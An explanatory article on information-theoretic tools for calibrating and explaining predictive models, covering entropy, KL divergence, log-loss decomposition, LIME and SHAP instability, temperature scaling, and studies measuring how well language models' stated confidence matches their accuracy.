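# Information-theoretic approaches to explaining and calibrating predictive models

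## What do information, calibration and explanation mean for a predictive model?

A predictive model takes what someone knows about a case and guesses something they don't know yet, such as whether a patient is ill or which word comes next in a sentence. Many models also return a probability with the guess. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so that predictions made at 90% are right about nine times in ten. People who rely on a model usually want it to be calibrated. They also tend to want an explanation of why it gave the answer it did, though the word "explanation" covers several different things. Information theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the study of communication in the 1940s, measures uncertainty in bits, and researchers have applied it to both calibration and explanation.

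*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) defines a probabilistic classifier as a function from the features of a case to a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. The features are the recorded facts, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, and the label is the thing to predict. If the only labels are "healthy" and "ill", one number is enough, because the two probabilities sum to 1. A neural network typically computes a raw score for each label and then rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The rescaling does not guarantee that these numbers match real-world frequencies.

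A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a probabilistic classifier with a very long list of labels. The labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability that each token comes next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So a 90% probability for a token is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next, which can differ from how likely the finished claim is to be true.

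We can illustrate most of the definitions with a small example of 1,000 patients, 500 of whom are ill, and a model that always outputs one of two values.

| Model's probability of illness | Patients | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Real models produce many different outputs, and a hospital would have to follow up many patients to learn the values in the last column. But the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

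### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss 1 bit, and an outcome with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The logarithm makes surprises add up: two independent coin tosses have a joint probability of 1/4 and a joint surprise of 2 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, which is common in machine learning.)

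Entropy is the average surprise of a random outcome Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For the patients, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers, because each patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy before anyone looks at the score. Apart from the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when a choice is made in stages. Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their entropy is 1.459 bits. A doctor could instead first settle whether the most likely diagnosis is correct (1 bit) and then, in the half of cases where it isn't, choose between the other two at odds of two to one (0.918 bits). The total is still 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits.

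Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the score S is known:

H(Y|S) = Σ p(s) H(Y|S = s)

Among the 500 patients with a score of 0.95, 80% are ill. At that rate, the surprise is 0.322 bits when a patient is ill and 2.322 bits when a patient is healthy, so the entropy in this group is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. In the low-scoring group 20% are ill, which gives the same entropy. The average across the two groups is therefore 0.722 bits.

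Mutual information is the difference, the average number of bits by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the illness:

I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

Here the mutual information between score and illness is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A doctor who calls every high-scoring patient ill and every low-scoring patient healthy will be right 80% of the time, but the score removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty about illness. Mutual information is symmetric, so the illness provides as much information about the score as the score does about the illness. It is zero only when the two are independent.

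The reduction in uncertainty is also an average, and uncertainty can increase in individual cases. If a disease affects 1% of people, the entropy before testing is only 0.08 bits. A test result that raises one person's risk to 50% increases the doctor's uncertainty about that person to 1 bit, even though the test reduces average uncertainty across the population.

The remaining measure compares two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra surprise someone suffers by using distribution Q when P is true:

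KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

In the high-scoring group, the true rate of illness is 0.8 and the model's probability is 0.95, so the KL divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.05), or 0.202 bits. The divergence is zero only when the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q agree, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. Swapping the two probabilities, so that 0.95 is the true rate and 0.8 the forecast, changes the divergence to 0.136 bits. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the rate of illness within each score group to the rate among all patients. The rates in the two groups are 80% and 20%, and the overall rate is 50%. Each group's divergence is 0.278 bits, so the average is also 0.278 bits.

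A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any computation can do with these quantities. Suppose someone computes Z from X alone, with or without some added randomness. Then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

No computation on data can add information about the outcome, as the formulas above define information (often called Shannon information). The model computed its score from the patients' records, so the records must hold at least 0.278 bits about their illness, and they may well hold more. Rounding the score, rescaling it or feeding it alone to a second model cannot recover the rest, which requires going back to the records. A model that orders a new blood test or searches the web can gain information, but only because it has acquired a new input.

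In a simple layered network that diagnoses an illness from a scan, each layer works only on the output of the layer before it, so information about the illness can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Yet most people can use only the diagnosis. The formulas don't account for how hard it is to extract information. A scan scrambled with a reversible code carries exactly as many bits about the illness as the original, which is why some researchers prefer V-information, a variant that counts only the information a limited family of predictors can use.

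### Calibration and log loss

A classifier with two labels is calibrated when, for every value s that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has a confidence of 0.7 in each of ten cases and gets seven of them right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A single patient is either ill or not, so a forecast of 0.7 for illness is off by 0.3 if the patient is ill and by 0.7 if not, and only a forecast of 0 or 1 can be exactly right.

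The model in the table fails this test. When it outputs 0.95, only 80% of patients are ill, and when it outputs 0.05, which amounts to 95% confidence in health, only 80% are healthy. A classifier whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and Lane notes that numerous studies have found this fault in real classifiers. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, whereas this model's two points would lie at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.05, 0.20).

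A miscalibrated model can still be right on average. The model's mean output over all 1,000 patients is 0.5, exactly the share who are ill. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this agreement global balance and point out that it is strictly weaker than calibration, because it does not constrain any particular score.

With more than two labels the definition itself divides. Lane lists three versions:

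- Confidence calibration checks only the label with the highest probability. It is the most common version.
- Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities for each label separately.
- Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once.

The strictest version matters when a less likely outcome would be a disaster. A doctor choosing a treatment may care more about a 5% chance of a fatal disease than about an 80% chance of a mild one, and a check on the top label alone does not test the 5% estimate.

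The calculation of 0.278 bits used the shares of 80% and 20%, not the model's outputs of 0.95 and 0.05. The mutual information would be the same if the model output 0.99 and 0.01 instead, or "red" and "blue". The score can therefore be both informative and overconfident. A score can also be calibrated but uninformative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado construct a case in which half the population has a 90% chance of the outcome and the other half a 10% chance, while the model outputs 1/2 for everybody. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its score carries no information about the outcome, even though its features carry 0.531 bits.

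Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For the patients, the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.95 in 800 cases, each of which contributes 0.074 bits, and 0.05 in the other 200, each of which contributes 4.322 bits. The average is 0.924 bits. A forecaster with no information about individual patients who always predicted 0.5 would score 1 bit, so by this measure the model is barely better than ignorance. The 200 confident mistakes account for nearly all of the loss. Part of the loss comes from miscalibration and the rest from missing information.

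Models are usually trained to minimise log loss. This is a good choice because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If 80% of a group are ill, predicting 0.8 for each member gives a lower average loss in the long run than predicting 0.95 or 0.6. A trained model may still be miscalibrated.

For language models, log loss is often reported as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain, so a coin toss has a perplexity of 2. In the OpenAI blog post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Pachocki puts the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test set at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4,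 and reports that the company has since gone below 0.8. The logarithm cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Its minimum is the entropy of the next token given everything before it, and Pachocki concedes, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes, that nobody knows this value. In the patient table, the corresponding minimum is known to be 0.722 bits for someone who sees only the score.

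### Three things that people call an explanation

Feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. If a model gives a patient a score of 0.95, for example, a blood marker might have added 0.30 to a starting value of 0.5 and a fever 0.20, while the patient's age subtracted 0.05. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats feature attribution as much narrower than explanation in general, which also includes similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the result. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel methods that measure the contributions of training examples or of a model's internal components.

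An attribution of this sort describes the model, but people easily mistake it for a statement about the disease. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from tabular data, separates the features that a model uses to predict from the features that someone should change to alter the outcome. For example, aspirin lowers a fever and may lower the model's score, but it doesn't treat the infection. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

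A different answer describes what happened inside the model between the record and the score. A model's route to its prediction is the sequence of its internal states or written reasoning steps, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal states. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off and observing how the output changes. A list of important inputs meets neither requirement. Two models can agree on every test patient even though one relies on a robust sign of illness and the other on a quirk of the data that will not hold at the next hospital. Information measures can help researchers study these differences, for example by estimating the mutual information between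 an internal state and a property of interest, or the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after an intervention. But Barez and colleagues caution that such quantities do not directly establish a causal mechanism.

A complete record of how the model reached its output would not help the patient understand that output. *Position* (2026), which treats explanation as a problem of causality, observes that people cannot comprehend a trace of billions of low-level operations, and calls for methods that group them into a few variables a person can follow. An explanation improves understanding only if it reflects the model's reasoning correctly and the reader can use it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats these as separate conditions and asks whether making an explanation more correct improves understanding at all.

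The law seems to use "explanation" in this human sense. The European Union's AI Act, as *FADO* quotes it, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from those who deploy AI systems in high-risk settings. What counts as meaningful will depend on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment may find the blood marker's 0.30, or any diagram of the network, less useful than knowing that only four in five patients with a score of 0.95 turn out to be ill.

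## What do today's explanations and confidence scores fail to tell a user?

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used methods for computing contributions like the 0.30 for the blood marker in the patient example. Both can explain any classifier, because they only feed it altered versions of a case and record how its output changes.

### How LIME and SHAP compute an attribution

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

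1. Make many altered copies of the case at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability it outputs.
3. Weight the copies by their similarity to the original, so that close copies count most.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few features, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

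An explanation can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME, an explanation method, showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

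SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output, and divides that difference among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the division rule from game theory. This rule, the Shapley value, gives each member of a team the average of what they add, over every order in which the members could have joined.

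Suppose a model uses only a blood marker and a fever. Its average output is 0.5. With the patient's marker known, the average rises to 0.75; with only the fever known, it is 0.60; with both, the output is 0.95. If the marker comes first, it adds 0.25 and the fever then adds 0.20. If the fever comes first, it adds 0.10 and the marker adds 0.35. The averages are 0.30 for the marker and 0.15 for the fever, and together with the starting value of 0.5 they sum to 0.95. For M features, the contribution of feature i is

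φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at 20, so most software estimates the sum. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted linear regression on altered copies, much like LIME but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. One is that the contributions sum exactly to the output. Another is that a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee both.

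SHAP also needs a way to represent unknown features, since most models can't run with missing values. It fills in values from other cases and averages the results. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible patients, such as a newborn with the weight of an adult.

Neither method checks whether the score is reliable. SHAP's contributions add up to 0.95 whether 95% or 80% of such patients are ill, so the user sees the same list. Miscalibration can also distort the contributions. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, treats explainability and the measurement of uncertainty as separate aims with separate tools, which fairly describes the practice. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how closely LIME's formula fits the model near the case. That would help users decide whether to believe the explanation, but not the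 prediction.

### Rankings that change from run to run

Because LIME's copies are random, two runs on the same case with the same model give somewhat different coefficients, and sometimes a different list of important features. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method. In *S-LIME* (2021), 100 runs on a single case from a breast cancer dataset did not all produce the same top five features. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) points out that a person who sees the explanation change cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

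*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports running LIME ten times on each of 100 images and comparing how the runs ranked the ten most important patches. Agreement averaged 0.889 on Kendall's W, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. So the variation between runs can be fairly mild, but it depends on the data and on how many altered copies of the input LIME uses. More copies reduce the noise, but *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same list every time, which only hides the variation.

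A stable list of features can still be wrong. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated artificial data with eight features and used a decision tree to split the cases into six regions. In each region, three known features determined the label. They then trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. LIME tended to select the features that divided the regions, and in several regions it mostly missed the three that determined the label. When the researchers drew the copies for one of these cases from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, the right features appeared. But someone explaining a real prediction would not know which width to choose, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the choice as especially hard when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues also found,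 reassuringly, that 50 runs on a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, consistently selected the same features for each of two defendants.

The researchers could spot the errors only because they had generated the data and knew each feature's correct contribution. For a real scan or loan application, those contributions are usually unknown. Even with artificial data, the known answer describes the data, and a forest could in principle have learned something else. The explanations did recover the right features at close range, which suggests that it hadn't.

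Exact SHAP values have no sampling noise, so they are the same every time for a fixed model and fixed comparison data, but retraining the model can change them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The cause is correlated features. In a lending model, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies more on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, so it can't stay the same after retraining.

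Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of 25 or more models, which brings reversals below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. The average is useful to someone who wants to know which features matter for the task. It is less useful to an applicant rejected by one particular model, since that model may really have relied on income. The unstable SHAP values are correct about that model, but a lender who gives income as the reason for the decision is describing a chance result of training.

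### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Would the model's score fall if treatment lowered the blood marker? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Here "complete" has a different meaning from the one in the last theorem: the contributions must sum to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output over some comparison cases. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its contributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that completeness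 and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

Two more assumptions concern the setting. First, the range of possible models must be moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near one case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, some of the comparison cases must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. The patient has a marker value of 5, and the comparison cases are split evenly between values of 2 and 8.

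| Marker value | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (half the comparison cases) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 (the patient) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 8 (the other half) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both models have an average output of 0.5 on the comparison cases and give the patient 0.8. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to be +0.3 in both. Yet lowering the marker from 5 to 4 reduces the score in model A and raises it in model B, so a doctor who reads +0.3 as "a lower marker would mean a lower score" will be wrong about model B. By linearity, the same argument applies to models that add up the effects of many features. In general, any rule for reading the contributions that reliably detects a given behaviour in some models will falsely detect it at least as often in others.

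The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained models behave this way. Its conclusion doesn't hold for linear models, where each feature has the same effect everywhere, or for plain gradients when the question is about tiny changes, which is what a gradient measures. LIME need not be complete, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The contribution of +0.3 is also correct as a measure of how far the marker moved this patient's score from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In the example, running each model once with a marker value of 4 is enough.

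### Calibrated and still uninformative

Confidence scores can be calibrated without separating positive cases from negative ones. This is true of the model that gave everybody a probability of 1/2, and of any forecaster who always states the base rate. If a disease affects 1% of people, giving everyone a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help decide whom to test. To detect this failure, researchers need a measure of how well scores separate cases. A common one is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Like log loss, it depends on both calibration and separation, so a poor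 score alone does not show which is lacking.

### How well do language models state their confidence?

A user can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right, but the reply is more text and need not match the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. Several studies in 2026 compared these confidence statements with actual outcomes.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's stated chances of success on the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103.

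The probabilities did carry some information. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or above, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, although with only nine successes a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. Always predicting the overall success rate, 9/87, would have scored 0.093, far better than the model, although nobody knew that rate beforehand. But a constant prediction can't distinguish promising problems from hopeless ones, so a mathematician choosing where to start would do better with the model's overconfident probabilities.

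The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the researchers selected problems by their stated chance. This wouldn't make a forecaster who is calibrated at every level look overconfident. But if the estimates are noisy, it favors problems that the model has overrated, and the gap might be smaller on a list drawn up by mathematicians. The study also has no data on chances below 50%, and the 87 results were not independent because some problems shared a method of proof. The researchers did not fix the amount of effort per problem, so more work might have solved a few more, but it is very unlikely to have solved another 45.

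ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each. Two models had a slightly better Brier score than the volunteer. The table adds the score that each would have earned by stating its own overall accuracy every time, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins.

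| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two leading models beat the volunteer partly because they answered more questions correctly. The volunteer had the lowest calibration error and the largest improvement over the constant forecast, but Claude Opus 4.6 came close on both measures, and its stated confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant confidence of 55%.

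ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five models did worse than a "calibrated-random" score of 0.1875, which someone would earn by guessing among four options and always stating 25%. This sounds more damning than it is. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says so is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet it beat the constant forecast for its own accuracy. The comparison with people rests on a single volunteer, and the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Keeping the questions private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them.

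Multiple-choice questions are some way from office work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, with tools to search it, and asked each question three times. In the harder condition, the relevant files sat among many irrelevant ones. These are the answers in that condition to which the models gave a confidence of 90% or more:

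| Model | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4% | 78.2% |

Three of the six were close to calibrated in this range, and the other three were overconfident by 17 to 19 percentage points. But when the first three stated 80% to 89% confidence, they were right only 58% to 65% of the time, based on about 25 answers each.

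Some of the apparent overconfidence may be marking error, because the grading program looked for the expected wording and could reject "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez, who works for a company and was the study's only human reviewer, audited the grader and found two of the 41 questions defective. The paper therefore does not rank the models. It also reports that the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80% or more, a share that falls to about half under a provisional regrading. This share is weak evidence about calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that gave nearly every answer 93% confidence would also make most of its mistakes at high confidence.

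The more serious problem for a user is that the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. When Sánchez supplied only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, and 83% of them were right. A user who knew this could replace each score with 83%, which would be calibrated on these questions, but they would have no better idea which 21 answers were wrong.

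## How much of a model's error is miscalibration and how much is missing information?

Log loss combines the cost of miscalibration with the cost of missing information. A short derivation shows how much each contributes.

### Splitting log loss in two

Take all the cases that receive the same score s, and let c(y) be the true frequency of label y among them. Their average log loss is

−Σ c(y) log₂ s(y) = Σ c(y) log₂ [c(y)/s(y)] − Σ c(y) log₂ c(y)

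The two sides are equal because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts Σ c(y) log₂ c(y). Its first sum is the KL divergence from the true frequencies to the score, and the rest is the entropy of the label within the group. Averaging over all scores gives

expected log loss = E[KL(C‖S)] + H(Y|S)

where C stands for the true frequencies among cases with score S. The KL term is the calibration error, which is zero only for a calibrated model. The entropy term is the refinement error, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the score and interprets it correctly. Since H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S), we can also write

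expected log loss = H(Y) − I(Y;S) + E[KL(C‖S)]

A forecaster who knows only the overall frequencies has a loss of H(Y). The information in the score reduces this loss, and miscalibration increases it.

For the 1,000 patients, the calibration error is 0.202 bits and the refinement error is 0.722 bits, which add up to the loss of 0.924 bits. The score carries 0.278 bits about the illness, so overconfidence wastes nearly three quarters of its value. If the outputs were 0.99 and 0.01, the score would carry the same information, but the calibration error would be 0.618 bits and the loss would be 1.340 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from always predicting 0.5.

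Frederick Sanders published this split for the Brier score in a meteorology journal in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to proper scoring rules in general in 1983, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). For the Brier score, the squared difference replaces the KL divergence. The patients' Brier score is then 0.1825, of which 0.0225 is calibration error and 0.16 is refinement error. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25, so overconfidence loses only a quarter of the improvement that calibrated predictions would make over that baseline. The share of the error that comes from miscalibration therefore depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises confident mistakes.

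### What recalibration can repair

A hospital that had followed up enough patients could replace the output 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.05 with 0.20. The calibration error would disappear and the loss would fall to 0.722 bits, the lowest any replacement can achieve. Recalibration computes a new score g(S) from the old score alone, so by the data processing inequality the new score can't contain more information about the illness than the old one. The information and the refinement error stay the same if recalibration keeps different scores different, but merging scores can raise the refinement error. For example, giving everyone 0.5 would also produce a calibrated score, but the refinement error would rise to 1 bit.

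Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turned this limit into a way of measuring both errors. They proved that

refinement error = the lowest loss that any function g can achieve by post-processing the score

calibration error = the original loss − that lowest loss

Because log loss is strictly proper, the best replacement for a score s is the true frequency among the cases that received it, and the remaining loss is the entropy within that group. We can therefore estimate both errors by fitting a recalibration function. The drop in loss estimates the error from miscalibration, and the remaining loss estimates the error from missing information.

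The usual function for neural networks is temperature scaling, which dates from 2017. It divides the network's raw scores z by one number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With two labels, the formula divides the logarithm of the odds by T. The natural logarithm is 2.94 for odds of 19 to 1 (a probability of 0.95) and 1.39 for odds of 4 to 1 (0.80). Dividing 2.94 by 1.39 gives 2.12, the temperature that corrects the high-scoring patients and, by symmetry, the low-scoring ones. In practice, developers choose the T that minimises log loss on held-out data. Using the training data would usually give too low a temperature, because the network makes fewer mistakes there.

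Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first, so accuracy stays the same. It also leaves the refinement error unchanged, and it is hard to overfit because it fits only one number. With three or more labels, though, it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence in its top label. It also can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. If a model gives everyone too high a probability of illness, changing the temperature will fix some scores and worsen others. Berta and colleagues proved that temperature scaling removes the whole calibration error of a linear classifier if the two classes are equally common and their features follow bell curves of the same shape. If the classes aren't equally common, removing the error also requires adding a constant. Isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as the score rises, can correct more kinds of error but overfits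 more easily.

To lower the refinement error, we need information from outside the score. Suppose a second test is also calibrated at 80% and 20%, and makes its mistakes independently of the recalibrated model. When both give 0.80, about 94% of patients are ill, and when they disagree, half are. Knowing both scores reduces the refinement error from 0.72 to 0.54 bits. But a doctor who averages the two scores will state 0.80 where the true rate is 94%, which adds a calibration error of 0.08 bits. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that averaging calibrated models generally breaks calibration in this way. The average still has a lower total loss than either score alone, and recalibrating it would remove the extra error.

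### Refine, then calibrate

Neural networks usually train on the same data many times, and each pass is an epoch. To avoid overfitting, developers measure the loss on separate validation data after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest loss, a practice called early stopping. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error in an image classifier and found that they reached their minimums at different epochs. The refinement error was still falling after the total loss had started to rise.

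A likely reason is that a network eventually separates its training examples almost perfectly. From then on, it can reduce the training loss mainly by becoming more confident. Its accuracy on new images doesn't keep up with its confidence, so the calibration error grows even while the network gets better at telling the labels apart. Stopping training at the lowest total loss is a compromise between the two errors.

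The compromise is unnecessary if the developer can remove most of the calibration error afterwards. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend "refine, then calibrate". After each epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation data and records the remaining loss, then keeps the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and applies its temperature. Berta and colleagues compared the two stopping rules on three small-image datasets, training each network ten times. Both columns show the log loss on test images after temperature scaling.

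| Images | Network | Stop at lowest loss | Stop at lowest loss after scaling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 3.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.8% |
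| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | none |

These gains are small, but fitting a temperature takes little time. The 95% intervals for the two rules overlap on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where accuracy barely changed. On the two easier datasets, stopping at the lowest Brier score worked about as well and required no fitting during training.

Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets, and it helped on most of those with at least 10,000 rows. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the rule can overfit when there is little validation data. In a mathematical model of logistic regression, they varied the penalty on large weights instead of the training time, and calibration error and refinement error again reached their minima at different points. Which error reached its minimum first as the penalty weakened depended on how the useful information was spread over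 the features. Where the minima were far apart, choosing the penalty by refinement error cut the loss by up to 25%.

### Why calibration error is hard to measure

Most studies report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, instead of the KL divergence. To compute it, they sort the n cases into bins by confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / n) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

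For the patients it is 0.15, because both groups have a gap of 15 percentage points. This is easier to interpret than 0.202 bits, but it treats all gaps of the same size alike. A model that predicts 0.65 when the true frequency is 0.50 also has a gap of 0.15, but its KL divergence is only 0.068 bits. For the same gap, the KL divergence is much larger when the model is nearly certain, because it assigns very little probability to the rare cases where it is wrong.

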